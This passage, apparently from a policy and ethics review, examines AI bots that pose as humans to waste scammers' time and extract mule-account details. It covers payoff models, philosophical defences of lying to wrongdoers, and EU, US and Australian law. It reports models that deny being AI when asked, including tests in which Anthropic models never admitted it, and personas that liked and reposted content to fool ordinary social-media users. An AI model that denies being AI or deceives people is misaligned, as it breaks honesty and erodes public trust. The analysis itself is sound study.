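Better mimicry did not necessarily hurt the scammer. As mimicry alone rose to 0.75, the scammer's average payoff dipped from 14.8 points to 12.1, then rose to 20.1. Satyam and colleagues suggest that longer conversations bring in more revenue per turn, but under their rules the scammer earns nothing per turn. A likelier explanation is that scammers see fewer suspicious signals and abandon fewer conversations, so they avoid the 20-point penalty and lose fewer real victims.

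The scoring also leaves out the main harm that disclosure does to scammers, which is that they might lose the payment account they reveal. A scammer loses no points for revealing an account, so one who is sure the contact is a bot can lose less by disclosing it than by hanging up. A real scammer would have a reason to be more careful. The payoffs also call for some caution, because the paper gives the scammer's average at the same baseline as 28.0 in one table and 14.8 in another without explaining the difference.

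In Basta and colleagues' game, the two scores always cancel out, so the two sides can never both gain. Satyam and colleagues' scoring is more realistic in this respect, since a bot can obtain an account while the scammer profits from other victims.

### Why the two thresholds differ

The break-even formula gives a threshold of 87.5%, while the game gives 55% to 60%. Both depend on V, the scammer's average profit from a real person, and L, the average loss to a bot:

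break-even bot share = V / (V + L)

In the formula's example, a real person is worth $35 to the scammer ($40 minus the $5 cost of the conversation) and a bot costs $5, so the threshold is 35 / (35 + 5) = 87.5%. The baseline payoffs in the game give 52.9 / (52.9 + 32.3), or about 62%. The simulated threshold is slightly lower, probably because scammers who expect more bots advance more slowly and abandon more conversations, including some with real victims.

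The gap is large because the game penalises scammers heavily for talking to bots. A scammer loses 5 points for each turn with a bot and earns 100 for a payment. If the payment is $2,000, each turn costs $100 and abandoning the conversation costs $400. Few scammers can have labour costs that high. Victims in the game pay about half the time, compared with 2% in the formula, but this isn't enough to offset the losses from bots.

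Stalling can also lower the formula's break-even share. If a bot keeps the scammer talking four times as long as an ordinary contact, the conversation costs the scammer $20 instead of $5, and the share falls from 87.5% to 64%. Conversely, when Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the average payoff at a 30% bot share rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points. They caution that their thresholds describe the model's baseline and aren't forecasts.

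### Accounts that scammers never replace

The researchers also simulated whole campaigns, in which the scammer started with 50 mule accounts and the defender with 1,000 email identities. Neither side could replace its losses, and every disclosure immediately removed one account. All 16 campaigns ended when the scammer ran out of accounts. With 1,000 contacts a day, a typical campaign lasted about 16 hours.

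That outcome follows mostly from simple arithmetic. When 30% of contacts are bots and 24% of bots obtain an account, about 7 in 100 conversations remove an account, so 50 accounts last for roughly 700 conversations, close to the 681 in the simulation. In practice, scammers can buy more accounts, several bots may obtain the same account, and a bank may take days to act.

Having eight times as many contacts, with the same number of bots among them, helped the scammer much more than working faster did. The scammer got through 3,934 conversations before running out of accounts, up from 1,077, and the average payoff nearly doubled. If AI lets scammers contact far more people, defenders will have to add bots at a similar rate just to keep the share of bots among contacts constant.

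The model would be more realistic if scammers had to pay to replace closed accounts, and this could make bots look more effective than the simple formula does. Suppose a new mule account costs $500, 18% of bot conversations lead to a disclosure, and banks promptly close every disclosed account. Each bot conversation then costs the scammer another $90 on average, and the break-even share falls from 87.5% to 27%. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to $0.10, the share rises only to 31%, because AI doesn't make the accounts cheaper. The $500 is invented and the assumption about banks is optimistic, but the calculation suggests closing accounts could deter automated scammers much more than wasting their time.

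### Data that would test the models

Leaked business records can supply some of the missing numbers. Qurium (2025), a Swedish digital-security organisation, analysed records from a network of call centres in Israel, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Ukraine that sold fake investments. About 7% of the people who signed up became victims, and the network paid recruiters roughly $1,000 per victim. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire*, 27,000 victims deposited $247 million between 2021 and 2024, an average of about $9,100 each.

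After the recruiter's payment, the average sign-up was therefore worth about $570, compared with $40 in the invented example. If staff costs were $50 per sign-up, bots would have to make up about 91% of sign-ups to remove the profit. This estimate is rough because the 7% covers 12 months and the deposits cover four years.

The call centres paid recruiters only after a victim's first deposit, so a bot that signed up but never deposited money would take up staff time but earn the recruiter no commission. The recruiter would lose the money spent on the advertisement that attracted the bot. Bots might therefore make scam advertising unprofitable before they made the call centres unprofitable. Neither model includes this possibility.

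The staff cost of an unsuccessful contact is harder to find. Basta and colleagues write that data on real scammers' decisions is inaccessible for ethical and legal reasons, so they had to invent a scoring rule. Leaked call logs and payrolls could show how long staff spend on people who never pay and when they give up. Records of what scammers pay for mule accounts, and how long each account lasts after a bot reports it, would show whether the $500 example is realistic.

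Operators could test the trade-off between probing and cover without records from scammers. They could randomly assign some bots to ask for the account as soon as the scammer mentions payment and others to wait. They would then compare how many accounts each group obtains and how many scammers leave.

Testing deterrence would take more coordination, because several operators would have to direct their bots at the same call centre for weeks and compare it with a similar one. They would need to track how quickly scammers hang up and how many real victims report losses. If scammers hung up sooner but just as many victims reported losses, the extra bots would be reducing the intelligence collected without protecting anyone.

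## The ethics of deceiving scammers with AI

Almost everything a baiting bot tells a scammer is false, and the bot is useful only while the scammer believes it. Many people see nothing wrong with this. "Ethically, I see zero issues," one scambaiter told Alsyefi and colleagues. "These people are thieves, simple." A more careful defence has three premises:

1. The scammer has started a wrongful deception.
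2. The scammer has no claim to a truth that would help complete it.
3. The operator deceives the scammer only as far as protecting other people requires.

If all three conditions hold, the scammer has no grounds for complaint. But bots also talk to people who have not started a scam, some scammers work under threat of violence, and some scambaiters carry on long after they have stopped protecting anyone.

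### Lying to a would-be murderer

Philosophers have long tested such arguments with the case of a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. The French writer Benjamin Constant thought a friend sheltering the victim could lie. In his view, people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Immanuel Kant disagreed, arguing in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* that the friend must answer truthfully whatever the consequences.

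Kant's position would rule out every baiting bot, so his reasons matter. Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* that Kant's essay on lying is about law rather than personal ethics. Kant claims that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general. Timmermann, who has written a book on the essay, calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically". It looks especially weak for scams, because people could still trust contracts if the only lies allowed were those banks tell thieves.

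By the 1790s Kant also held that truthfulness is an ethical duty that speakers owe to themselves, so nothing the listener does can cancel it. This view is harder to answer, and anyone who accepts it should reject baiting bots along with all undercover police work. Most people don't accept it when a life is at stake. Kant himself, in his lectures of the 1770s, had allowed untruthful statements in certain extreme cases.

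Constant's principle is a better starting point. Under it, scammers lose their claim to the truth because of the harm they plan, so their own dishonesty matters less than it first seems. Some of Kant's defenders would let the friend lie because the murderer is hiding his intentions. But Timmermann points out that in the traditional story the murderer arrives openly with his sword drawn, and it would be strange if his openness entitled him to an honest answer. Similarly, a blackmailer who truthfully threatens to publish someone's photographs has no better claim to the truth than a fake bank official.

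The friend in the story also cannot stay silent, because the murderer threatens to kill him too, whereas a phone company can block the call. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok starts from a presumption against lying and asks first whether a truthful alternative would do, then whether the liar's reasons would satisfy reasonable people who heard them. Blocking the call deceives nobody, so only the scammer's lost time and any payment details the bot obtains can justify the deception.

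### Callers and strangers who have done nothing wrong

The case for deceiving scammers doesn't justify deceiving innocent callers. A legitimate caller who is sent to a bot by mistake usually loses little. TPG's network returns such callers to the customer in under 20 seconds, and a mistake that short is easy to excuse if false positives are rare. It would be much harder to excuse if the system had no way out, because a bot designed to keep scammers talking would also delay a hospital receptionist trying to reach a patient.

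A legitimate call centre can lose more than a scam operation when a bot wastes its callers' time. Most of the callers in Lenny's published recordings were salespeople, not scammers. Unwanted sales calls are a nuisance, but the sellers aren't stealing, and ten minutes with a recording may cost them a commission. The defence above therefore doesn't justify sending every unknown caller to a bot, which would need a separate argument that nuisance callers deserve the same treatment.

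Lists of scammers' phone numbers carry a similar risk. Scammers can fake the number that appears on a phone. Alsyefi and colleagues describe cases in which scammers faked scambaiters' numbers, and victims and other scambaiters then called the wrong people. One participant's forum tries to prevent this by listing only numbers that members have confirmed. The fake-jobs system Anansi relied on numbers that the public had reported, so it may have texted people who had never sent a scam.

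Scammers who discover a scambaiter sometimes retaliate by "swatting", which means making a hoax call that sends armed police to the scambaiter's home. People have died in such raids, according to Button, a criminologist at the University of Portsmouth. This danger is a good reason to use bots instead of volunteers. But if a model invents an address for its persona that happens to exist, a scammer could send police to a stranger's home. One of the scambaiters whom Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed checks that the addresses he uses don't belong to real people. A company with thousands of personas needs to check the address of each one.

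#### The lonely stranger

Romance-baiting scams begin the way friendships do, so a bot that waits for them on social media may also attract people who just want company. Such a person could lose what felt like a friendship. After the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which people chatted for a week with a program they took for a person, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That participant had agreed to join a study, and the researchers screened for distress, monitored the chats and explained the deception at the end. A stranger who befriended a baiting bot would get no explanation and might conclude that another friend had stopped replying.

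Spokoyny and colleagues built safeguards into Chatterbox to reduce this risk. The bot never makes first contact, and if the other person stops writing, it doesn't try to revive the conversation. This loses some scammers but lets a stranger leave easily. A team member approved the first ten interactions with each new contact, and the team ended any conversation that didn't clearly resemble a scam. The researchers also removed contact details from the transcripts and avoided identifying anyone.

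The ethics board at the researchers' university approved the deception and waived the usual requirement for informed consent. It concluded that the risk to the people the bot talked to was minimal. Asking for consent would have defeated the purpose, because a scammer who knew about the study would leave.

The ten-message check is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Links and payment details usually came much later, so a reviewer often had only greetings and small talk to judge. Later reviews could catch a mistake, but by then a lonely person might have been writing for days. The researchers expect such mistakes to be rare but don't estimate how often they happened. Most conversations never produced a link or an account, and while these were probably scams that stopped early, the transcripts can't prove that all of them were.

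The bot could also prompt an innocent person to say something that looks incriminating. Spokoyny and colleagues suggest that a future version could drop hints, for example by having the persona envy a neighbour who paid for a swimming pool with cryptocurrency profits. A harmless stranger might reply with investment advice and start to look like a scammer. This resembles entrapment, in which an investigator leads someone into an offence they would not otherwise have committed. The bot can avoid this problem by letting the other person bring up money first.

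The email bot that Siadati and colleagues studied made first contact, but its operator chose addresses that earlier records linked to scams. If those records are reliable, this doesn't break the rule that the scammer has to start, because the scammer had already contacted someone else. The operator still has to consider whether the address belongs to someone whose email account a scammer has hacked.

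### Scammers who are forced to work

Gressel and colleagues' 145 interviews with insiders make it hard to treat scammers as criminals who deserve whatever happens to them. The insiders, most of whom had survived trafficking, described strict quotas, threats of violence for missing them, and inflated charges for basic amenities that kept workers in debt. One said the bosses charged workers for "breathing seaside air".

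These interviews can't show what share of scammers are coerced, because the researchers recruited many participants through charities and survivor networks, which people who scam willingly are unlikely to contact. Some call centres that sell fake investments employ ordinary paid staff, but a bot's operator rarely knows whether the person on the line is coerced.

If lying to scammers is permissible because they are wicked, then a coerced worker probably has a claim to the truth, at least if they type under threat of a beating. Under Constant's principle, that claim depends instead on the harm that the truth would do. If bank robbers force a passer-by to drive their getaway car, a witness may send the driver down a dead end, even though the driver is innocent, because the truth would still help the robbers. In the same way, a bot may mislead a trafficked worker about having savings to invest.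 But because the worker is innocent, any harm the bot does to them counts as fully as harm to anybody else, and nobody can dismiss it as deserved.

#### Who pays for a wasted hour

When a bot wastes an hour of a worker's time, the syndicate may make the worker bear the loss. How much depends partly on what the quota measures. If managers count new conversations, or contacts handed over to a senior specialist, a bot that plays along could even help the worker meet the target. After a handover, the specialist wastes time on a fake victim. If managers count money, the worker gets nothing for the hour and may be punished for it.

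In the worst case, workers have to stay at their desks until they reach their target, so they lose an hour of sleep for every hour they spend talking to a bot. The syndicate gets just as many real victims, only a little later, and the deception harms the workers, who have the least power to stop the scam.

The strongest reply is that an hour a scammer spends on a bot may spare a victim. Even a trafficked worker can only type for so many hours, and the next person on the list, who is also innocent, could lose their life savings. The managers choose to punish the worker, and if their threats were enough to protect a scam from interference, syndicates would have even more reason to use forced labour. This is a good argument against abandoning bots altogether, but it doesn't allow an operator to ignore the worker, just as police who raid a building still have to consider the hostages inside.

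Nobody has collected the facts needed to tell whether the reply succeeds in practice. Researchers could ask survivors what their quotas measured, whether managers knew about baiting bots, and what happened to a worker who spent a week talking to one. They would also need to know whether fewer people lose money when bots occupy a particular group of scammers. Without that information, an operator can't say how many victims a bot spares for each worker it puts at risk.

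Chatterbox's ethics protocol overlooks the risk to scammers in forced labour. Spokoyny and colleagues count scammers as human subjects and conclude that the research should cause them no tangible injury, mainly because it identifies nobody. Yet they note elsewhere in the paper that people in forced labour do much of the scamming. Anonymity protects these workers from the police and the public, but not from managers who already know their names and want to see results.

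Operators can still choose methods that shift more of the harm to the syndicate. Closing a mule account hurts whoever controls the money, whereas a month of small talk mainly uses up the time of the person typing. A bot that obtains the account details and then ends the conversation therefore seems easier to defend than one that stalls for as long as possible, although managers could still blame the worker who brought in the contact.

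### When deception stops protecting anyone

The aim of a bot determines how much deception it needs. A bot meant to occupy scammers' time has to deceive them for the whole call, and each extra minute is useful only if the scammer would otherwise have spent it on a real person. A bot that collects payment details can stop once it has them. About half of the human scambaiters in Alsyefi and colleagues' study described leaving quietly at that point. One participant instead tells the scammer about the trick, after as long as two hours, and said, "You can just hear the deflation." The reveal is satisfying, but it protects nobody and may teach the scammer to recognise the next bot.

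Some amateurs go much further. Button and Jack Whittaker studied 419eater, a forum founded in 2003 to fight emails that promise a fortune in return for a small fee. Members earn icons for achievements such as keeping up a very long exchange, obtaining a photograph of the scammer or getting a scammer to have a permanent tattoo. A pith helmet icon goes to members who send a scammer on a round trip of at least 200 miles, which can leave the person stranded. Many of the targets are poor West Africans. In one case, a scammer dressed as the children's book character Curious George and posed with a hired monkey. Button considers parts of the community racist and argues that such vigilantism may do more harm than good.

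Sorell (2019), in *Scambaiting on the Spectrum of Digilantism*, takes a more favourable view. Digilantism, or digital vigilantism, is punishment by exposing supposed wrongdoers online. Sorell places scambaiting at the milder end, far from groups that hunt paedophiles. The typical bait is a long, dull email exchange about an imaginary money transfer, and scambaiters have adopted some of their norms because those norms are relatively harmless. Sorell concludes that some digilantism is morally permissible, but accepts that scambaiters sometimes go too far.

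The two views are compatible, because Sorell judges the typical exchange and Button judges the practices that one forum rewards. A baiting bot's conversations are also much more like a dull exchange about a delayed payment than like those practices. The bot receives no trophies and doesn't get angry. Companies, unlike most vigilantes, also have regulators and customers who can object. However, a volunteer who goes too far harms one scammer, while a badly written prompt can cause the same mistake in thousands of conversations.

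Button and Whittaker recommend disrupting scams without confronting scammers. Whittaker helped to set up Petscams.com, where volunteers list websites that sell non-existent animals. Listing these websites is the kind of truthful alternative that Bok says people should look for before they lie. But volunteers can't list a mule account that scammers reveal only to people who seem ready to pay, and this is the strongest reason for deceiving scammers.

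#### Publishing the recordings

Publishing a call for entertainment or marketing is the hardest aim to justify as protection. Angheluta (2025), in *Scambaiting as Entrepreneurial Digilantism*, examined more than 5,000 YouTube videos and 6 million comments. Many scambaiters want to protect people, but they also depend on viewers for income. Viewers enjoy seeing scammers lose their temper, which gives scambaiters a reason to provoke them. The audience sees the scammer acting as a villain, but not the poverty or coercion that may have led the scammer to do this work.

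The best defence of these videos is that they educate viewers. A real call shows far more vividly than a bank's leaflet how a scammer builds pressure, and several of the scambaiters Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed began scambaiting after watching such videos. But viewers could learn this without the scammer's real voice or face if an actor read the transcript.

*Online Public Shaming* argues that shaming someone online is justifiable only if it is proportionate and the people doing it are accountable. Ridiculing a low-level worker to millions of people for one call seems disproportionate, especially as the recording may stay online for years and the syndicate's owners never appear in it. A company that publishes its bot's funniest calls also has a conflict of interest, because the calls advertise the company whether or not they prevent any scams.

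#### The confused old woman

O2's Daisy, Lenny and many human scambaiters pose as old people. Slow replies and odd answers seem more plausible from an older person, whom the scammer also expects to have savings. Daisy's admirers could argue that the joke is on the scammer, because Daisy wins.

The joke in O2's Daisy campaign works only because the audience, like the scammer, expects an old woman to be confused. Angheluta warns that scambaiting videos can reinforce stereotypes about victims as well as scammers. People who have just lost money to a scam may be less willing to report it if that means admitting they are like Daisy. Younger people may also conclude that only old people get scammed. No study has tested whether campaigns like O2's have either effect.

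Operators don't need the stereotype to hold a scammer's attention. Only nine of Chatterbox's 37 personas were over 60, and the largest group was in their fifties, yet scammers talked to them for days. Using a wider range of voices would be fairer and probably more effective, because it would also make a phone company's bots harder to recognise.

### Whether the bots weaken trust

Kant worried that lies harm everyone, not just the person who hears them. Even if his argument about contracts fails, a practical version of it deserves an answer. When a respectable institution uses baiting bots, it sets a precedent that AI may pose as a person whenever there is a good enough reason. A bank that does this to scammers might next do it to customers it suspects of fraud, and a debt collector might copy the bank. Each could claim to be protecting somebody. People would then have to wonder whether every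 unfamiliar voice was human, including that of a real employee calling to warn them about a scam.

Baiting bots also rely on models that deny being AI, a loophole that Gressel and colleagues want AI companies to close. If the companies made an exception for approved operators, criminals would try to pose as them. Defenders of the bots therefore have to accept some of this risk or show that access to such models can be controlled.

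The best answer to the worry about trust is that hiding something from an attacker differs from deceiving the public. Police forces tell everyone that they use plain-clothes officers without identifying them. Likewise, a phone company can disclose that it sends suspected scam calls to bots and how it corrects mistakes, and keep secret only which voices are artificial. Customers can then object or change provider. This openness also satisfies Bok's demand for reasons that people can examine in public. TPG and O2 have both announced their bots. If the bots reduced the number of scams, people might have more reason to trust a call.

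This answer covers only deception aimed at attackers, but Chatterbox also deceived ordinary users. To make the personas look real, the system liked and reposted popular content on Truth Social and Bluesky, followed suggested accounts and joined groups on Truth Social. Ordinary users saw this activity and couldn't know that it came from invented people. Each persona did only a little, but if many operators adopted the method, they would distort what people on these sites think others believe and enjoy. Decoy phone numbers avoid this problem because they can receive calls without any public activity.

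## Rules on undisclosed AI, recorded calls and shared intelligence

A bot that deceives only scammers may still break laws that require AI systems to identify themselves. The broadest is Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and makes no general exception for conversations with criminals.

### The European disclosure rule

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, which reproduces the current text, providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply where this is already obvious, but a good baiting bot is hard to recognise as AI.

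The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed other parts of the Act but did not delay or change this duty, and the only paragraph of Article 50 it amended concerns codes of practice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions one grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026 and covered only the duty to mark AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rules also bind companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, so an Australian company that supplied bots to a Dutch bank would have to comply.

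The European Commission (2026) interprets the article in guidelines dated 20 July. Simple rule-based replies don't count as AI, so Lenny's fixed recordings probably fall outside the rule, although they also deceive callers. The rule also excludes text that people properly review and send themselves as the main party to the conversation. The email bot that Siadati and colleagues studied might qualify for this exclusion, because a person approved every message. Chatterbox would not, because it could send several messages between checks. The Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure.

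Chatterbox would have another ground for exemption, since the Act excludes systems that serve only scientific research. A bank that used the same software to protect its customers would lose that exclusion.

A bot covered by the rule must identify itself as AI by the start of the first interaction and again whenever someone asks what it is. Scammers often ask this when screening contacts, so a bot that complied would be useless.

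Two related duties could also expose a bot. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic speech and images, which a scammer with the right software might detect. The company using the system must disclose deepfakes. The European Commission counts imitations of people who could plausibly exist as deepfakes, so an invented grandmother's voice or selfie might qualify.

### Whether a bank or phone company is authorised by law

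All these duties have an exception for systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". Where the duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI, the law must also include safeguards for other people's rights. The exception clearly covers some police work, and the European Commission gives an undercover AI agent as an example. It is unsettled whether the exception also covers private companies.

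A bank could point out that the article refers to authorised systems and doesn't limit who may use them. The Commission accepts that a law need not name an AI system if the system's use falls within an activity the law authorises. Banks already have legal duties to prevent fraud and money laundering, so a bank might argue that a baiting bot is just a new way to meet those duties.

But the Commission also expects the authorising law to specify the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use. A general duty to prevent fraud doesn't specify these for covert conversations. When the Commission extends the exception beyond the police, it mentions only "other Union or national public authorities". A company may also be legally allowed to talk to scammers without being authorised by law to investigate them.

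One example in the Commission's guidelines slightly helps the banks. The exception doesn't cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, and the examples of these include fraud hotlines run by financial institutions. There would be little need to exclude these hotlines if a private institution could never qualify. This is weak support, because the examples mainly illustrate reporting systems.

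The safer reading is that a private company needs a more specific law. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A member state could reduce the uncertainty by explicitly allowing phone companies to use bots on suspected scam calls, provided they quickly release legitimate callers and delete the recordings of their calls.

### Narrower laws in California and Utah

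American states take different approaches, but California and Utah both tie disclosure to commerce. California's Business and Professions Code section 17941 prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the communication to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

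Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires a supplier in a consumer transaction to disclose that it is using AI if the person clearly asks. People who provide services in regulated occupations have stricter duties. A supplier can avoid enforcement action by disclosing the AI at the start and throughout the interaction (Utah Code, 2025).

| Law | When disclosure is required | Baiting bot | Scammer's sales bot |
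|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious or an exception applies | Covered, unless an exception applies | Covered |
| California, section 17941 | When a bot deceives someone online to encourage a sale or influence a vote | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Utah, section 13-77-103 | When someone in a consumer transaction clearly asks | Probably not covered | Probably covered, if the victim asks |

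A baiting bot doesn't sell or supply anything to the scammer. California's law doesn't seem meant to cover a persona that pretends to want a fake investment, though a lawyer could argue that the persona is encouraging a "sale". These laws therefore leave more room for baiting bots than the European rule does. They also give people less protection from a scammer's romance-baiting bot in the weeks before it mentions money.

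### What AI developers allow

A company that rents a language model must also follow the developer's rules, which can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits fake personas meant "to convince people they are interacting with a human when they are not", and it bans selling tools for this purpose. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already prohibited using the model's output to convince people that they were talking to a person.

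*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the principles Anthropic uses to train its general-access models. Under these principles, a business may give Claude another name and personality, but it may not have Claude claim to be human when someone "directly and sincerely" asks. Claude should also basically never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with, which would include a scammer. Anthropic also has some specialised models that don't fully fit the document.

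Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, Anthropic's models were among those that never admitted to being AI. Those tests used older models, but Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's models have powered both the anti-scam email bot that Siadati and colleagues studied and CallFlow, the automated phone scam.

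#### Exempting approved operators

A model can't easily tell these two uses apart. Both involve an invented person, a false story and a request for financial details, and a scammer can write in the instructions that the bot works for a bank's fraud team. A rule strict enough to stop CallFlow would also stop the bots meant to catch it.

The developer could instead check who the customer is. Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, and it can agree different restrictions with government customers. The policy lists no such programme for baiting bots, and the government agreements wouldn't cover a private bank.

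A scammer could abuse an exemption by setting up a fake security company, stealing an approved customer's password or buying access from a dishonest employee. An approved company could also start using its bots on debtors or on customers who complain. Developers could limit the damage by approving a particular system instead of a whole company. For example, they could allow a bot to deny being AI only on calls that arrive through a named phone company's network, and check samples of the conversations. A thief with the password could not then use it to phone bank customers.

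Developers' rules have less effect on models that anyone can download. Chatterbox ran on such models, and criminals can use them too. A ban without exemptions might therefore hurt law-abiding operators more than determined scammers, though it would still stop scammers who lack the skill or equipment to run their own model.

### Recording the call

A bot has to process the scammer's speech to reply, and operators usually want to keep a recording or transcript as evidence. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act lets one party to a call record it without telling the other, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call and has a separate rule for calls involving mobile phones. It makes an exception for people gathering evidence of certain crimes against them, such as extortion and violent felonies,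 but not ordinary fraud. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority.

Scammers rarely sue over recorded calls, because they would have to identify themselves. A legitimate caller who reached a bot by mistake has a better reason to sue, and California lets people claim $5,000 for each violation of its call-recording law. Announcing that the company records its calls would solve the consent problem in many places. The announcement might not reveal the bot, but it might make the caller hang up.

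#### Who is a party to a diverted call

One-party consent works only if the operator is a party to the call. This is fairly simple on a decoy number, because the scammer has dialled the operator's own number. On a diverted call, the scammer has dialled a customer who never answers. The phone company can argue that it became the other party when its bot picked up, so the caller and the customer had no conversation to intercept. A caller could reply that the company took a call meant for the customer.

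In Australia, the legality of a baiting bot may depend on whether the bot or the customer counts as the call's intended recipient. The Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 defines interception as listening to or recording a communication as it passes over the network, without the knowledge of the person making it. If the bot is the recipient, the communication has already arrived when the bot hears it. If the customer is still the intended recipient, the bot may be listening while the communication is passing over the network. The Act has exceptions for some work by phone companies' staff, but it was not written with baiting bots in mind, and the question remains open. The customer's agreement to the service would help, but it would not count as the caller's consent.

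Another problem arises if the bot's supplier uses one client's calls to produce intelligence for others. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a privacy claim over customer-service calls go ahead, reasoning that a supplier of AI software may count as an eavesdropper if it is able to use the calls for its own purposes. The ruling came early in the case and did not find Google liable, and other courts have used a narrower test.

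#### People whom scammers mention

Scammers may give the bot a mule account holder's name, another victim's details or a stolen identity. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people this data belongs to, even though they took no part in the call. It recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, but the operator may process only the data it needs for that purpose.

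Article 10 of the GDPR is a bigger obstacle to shared lists of suspects. It allows organisations to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. How far this covers suspicions is disputed. An operator can reduce the risk by recording that a scammer asked for money to be sent to a particular account, without stating that the account holder is a criminal, and by deleting details about other victims once it has warned them.

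### Entrapment and police evidence

Entrapment law mainly limits the state. In the United States, entrapment is a defence if government agents induced someone to commit a crime they weren't already disposed to commit. In England, the House of Lords held in *R v Looseley* (2001) that judges should stop a prosecution when state agents have lured someone into an offence. The courts don't want the state to create crimes in order to punish them, and this reasoning doesn't normally apply to a phone company acting on its own.

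Most baiting bots would also pass the test that applies to the police. A scammer who rings a stranger, claims to be from a bank and names an account has already decided to commit fraud, and the bot only provides an opportunity. A bot is more likely to fail the test if it makes first contact and repeatedly suggests the crime.

If the police ask a company to run a bot, choose its targets or write its questions, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state. Entrapment rules could then restrict what the bot may persuade a scammer to do, and the limits on police surveillance could also apply. In the EU, police involvement could make it easier to use the AI Act's crime exception, which may allow the operator not to disclose the AI.

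If the company runs the bot independently and gives the police a recording afterwards, entrapment is usually less of a problem than the recording's reliability. The company has to show that nobody altered it, and should keep the bot's instructions and both sides of the conversation so that the defence can check who first suggested the payment. An illegal recording may be inadmissible. The European Commission says the AI Act's exception doesn't change the rules of evidence.

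None of this matters much if a bank only uses the information to investigate an account, because there is no trial. Siadati and colleagues nevertheless cite guidance that scambaiters should avoid entrapment, set clear limits, protect privacy and be transparent. They report that the bot's operator complied with US law but don't analyse the law in detail.

### Passing account details to a bank

The legal basis for sharing information depends on who sends it. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering, including the proceeds of fraud. This protection doesn't cover phone companies, but they can still send an account number to a bank if privacy and telecommunications law allow it.

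Australia has tried to bring both industries under one law. The Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires businesses in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and to report and respond to them. The government chose banks, phone companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors. The duties apply to a sector only once a minister has designated it, and detailed codes can add further duties. The largest penalties exceed A$50 million.

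The framework depends on "actionable scam intelligence", information that gives a business reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. Businesses must report it to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the main regulator, which can pass it on. A phone company that learns of a suspicious account through its bot may therefore have to act on the information as well as store it.

The framework doesn't require anyone to use baiting bots, and the general duty to take reasonable steps doesn't clearly override the laws on recording. An operator would be unwise to treat the framework as permission for every kind of deception.

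### When the flagged account belongs to an innocent person

A bank that freezes an account because of a bot's report may leave an innocent person unable to pay rent.

The Australian framework protects a business from liability for disrupting a suspected scam while it investigates, for up to 28 days, if it acts in good faith and in proportion to the evidence. If it finds that there was no scam, it must promptly reverse the action. This encourages banks to act before the money disappears, but an innocent customer may have no claim for losses during that time. The customer can complain to the bank and then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent ombudsman, but the framework's own route to compensation is mainly for people who lost money to a scam.

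In the EU, people can ask an organisation to show them the data it holds about them and correct any errors. These rights are harder to use if the person doesn't know which company supplied the report, and a bank may refuse to explain an account freeze because it must not alert a suspected money launderer.

Cifas, Britain's fraud database, has a useful standard. A member bank can record someone there only if its evidence is strong enough to support a report to the police. The customer can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell the bank to remove the entry. An account number from a single bot conversation would probably not meet that standard, but it could justify a closer look at the account. If the bank then clears the customer, every other bank that received the report needs the correction, or the customer may have to clear their name again at each one.
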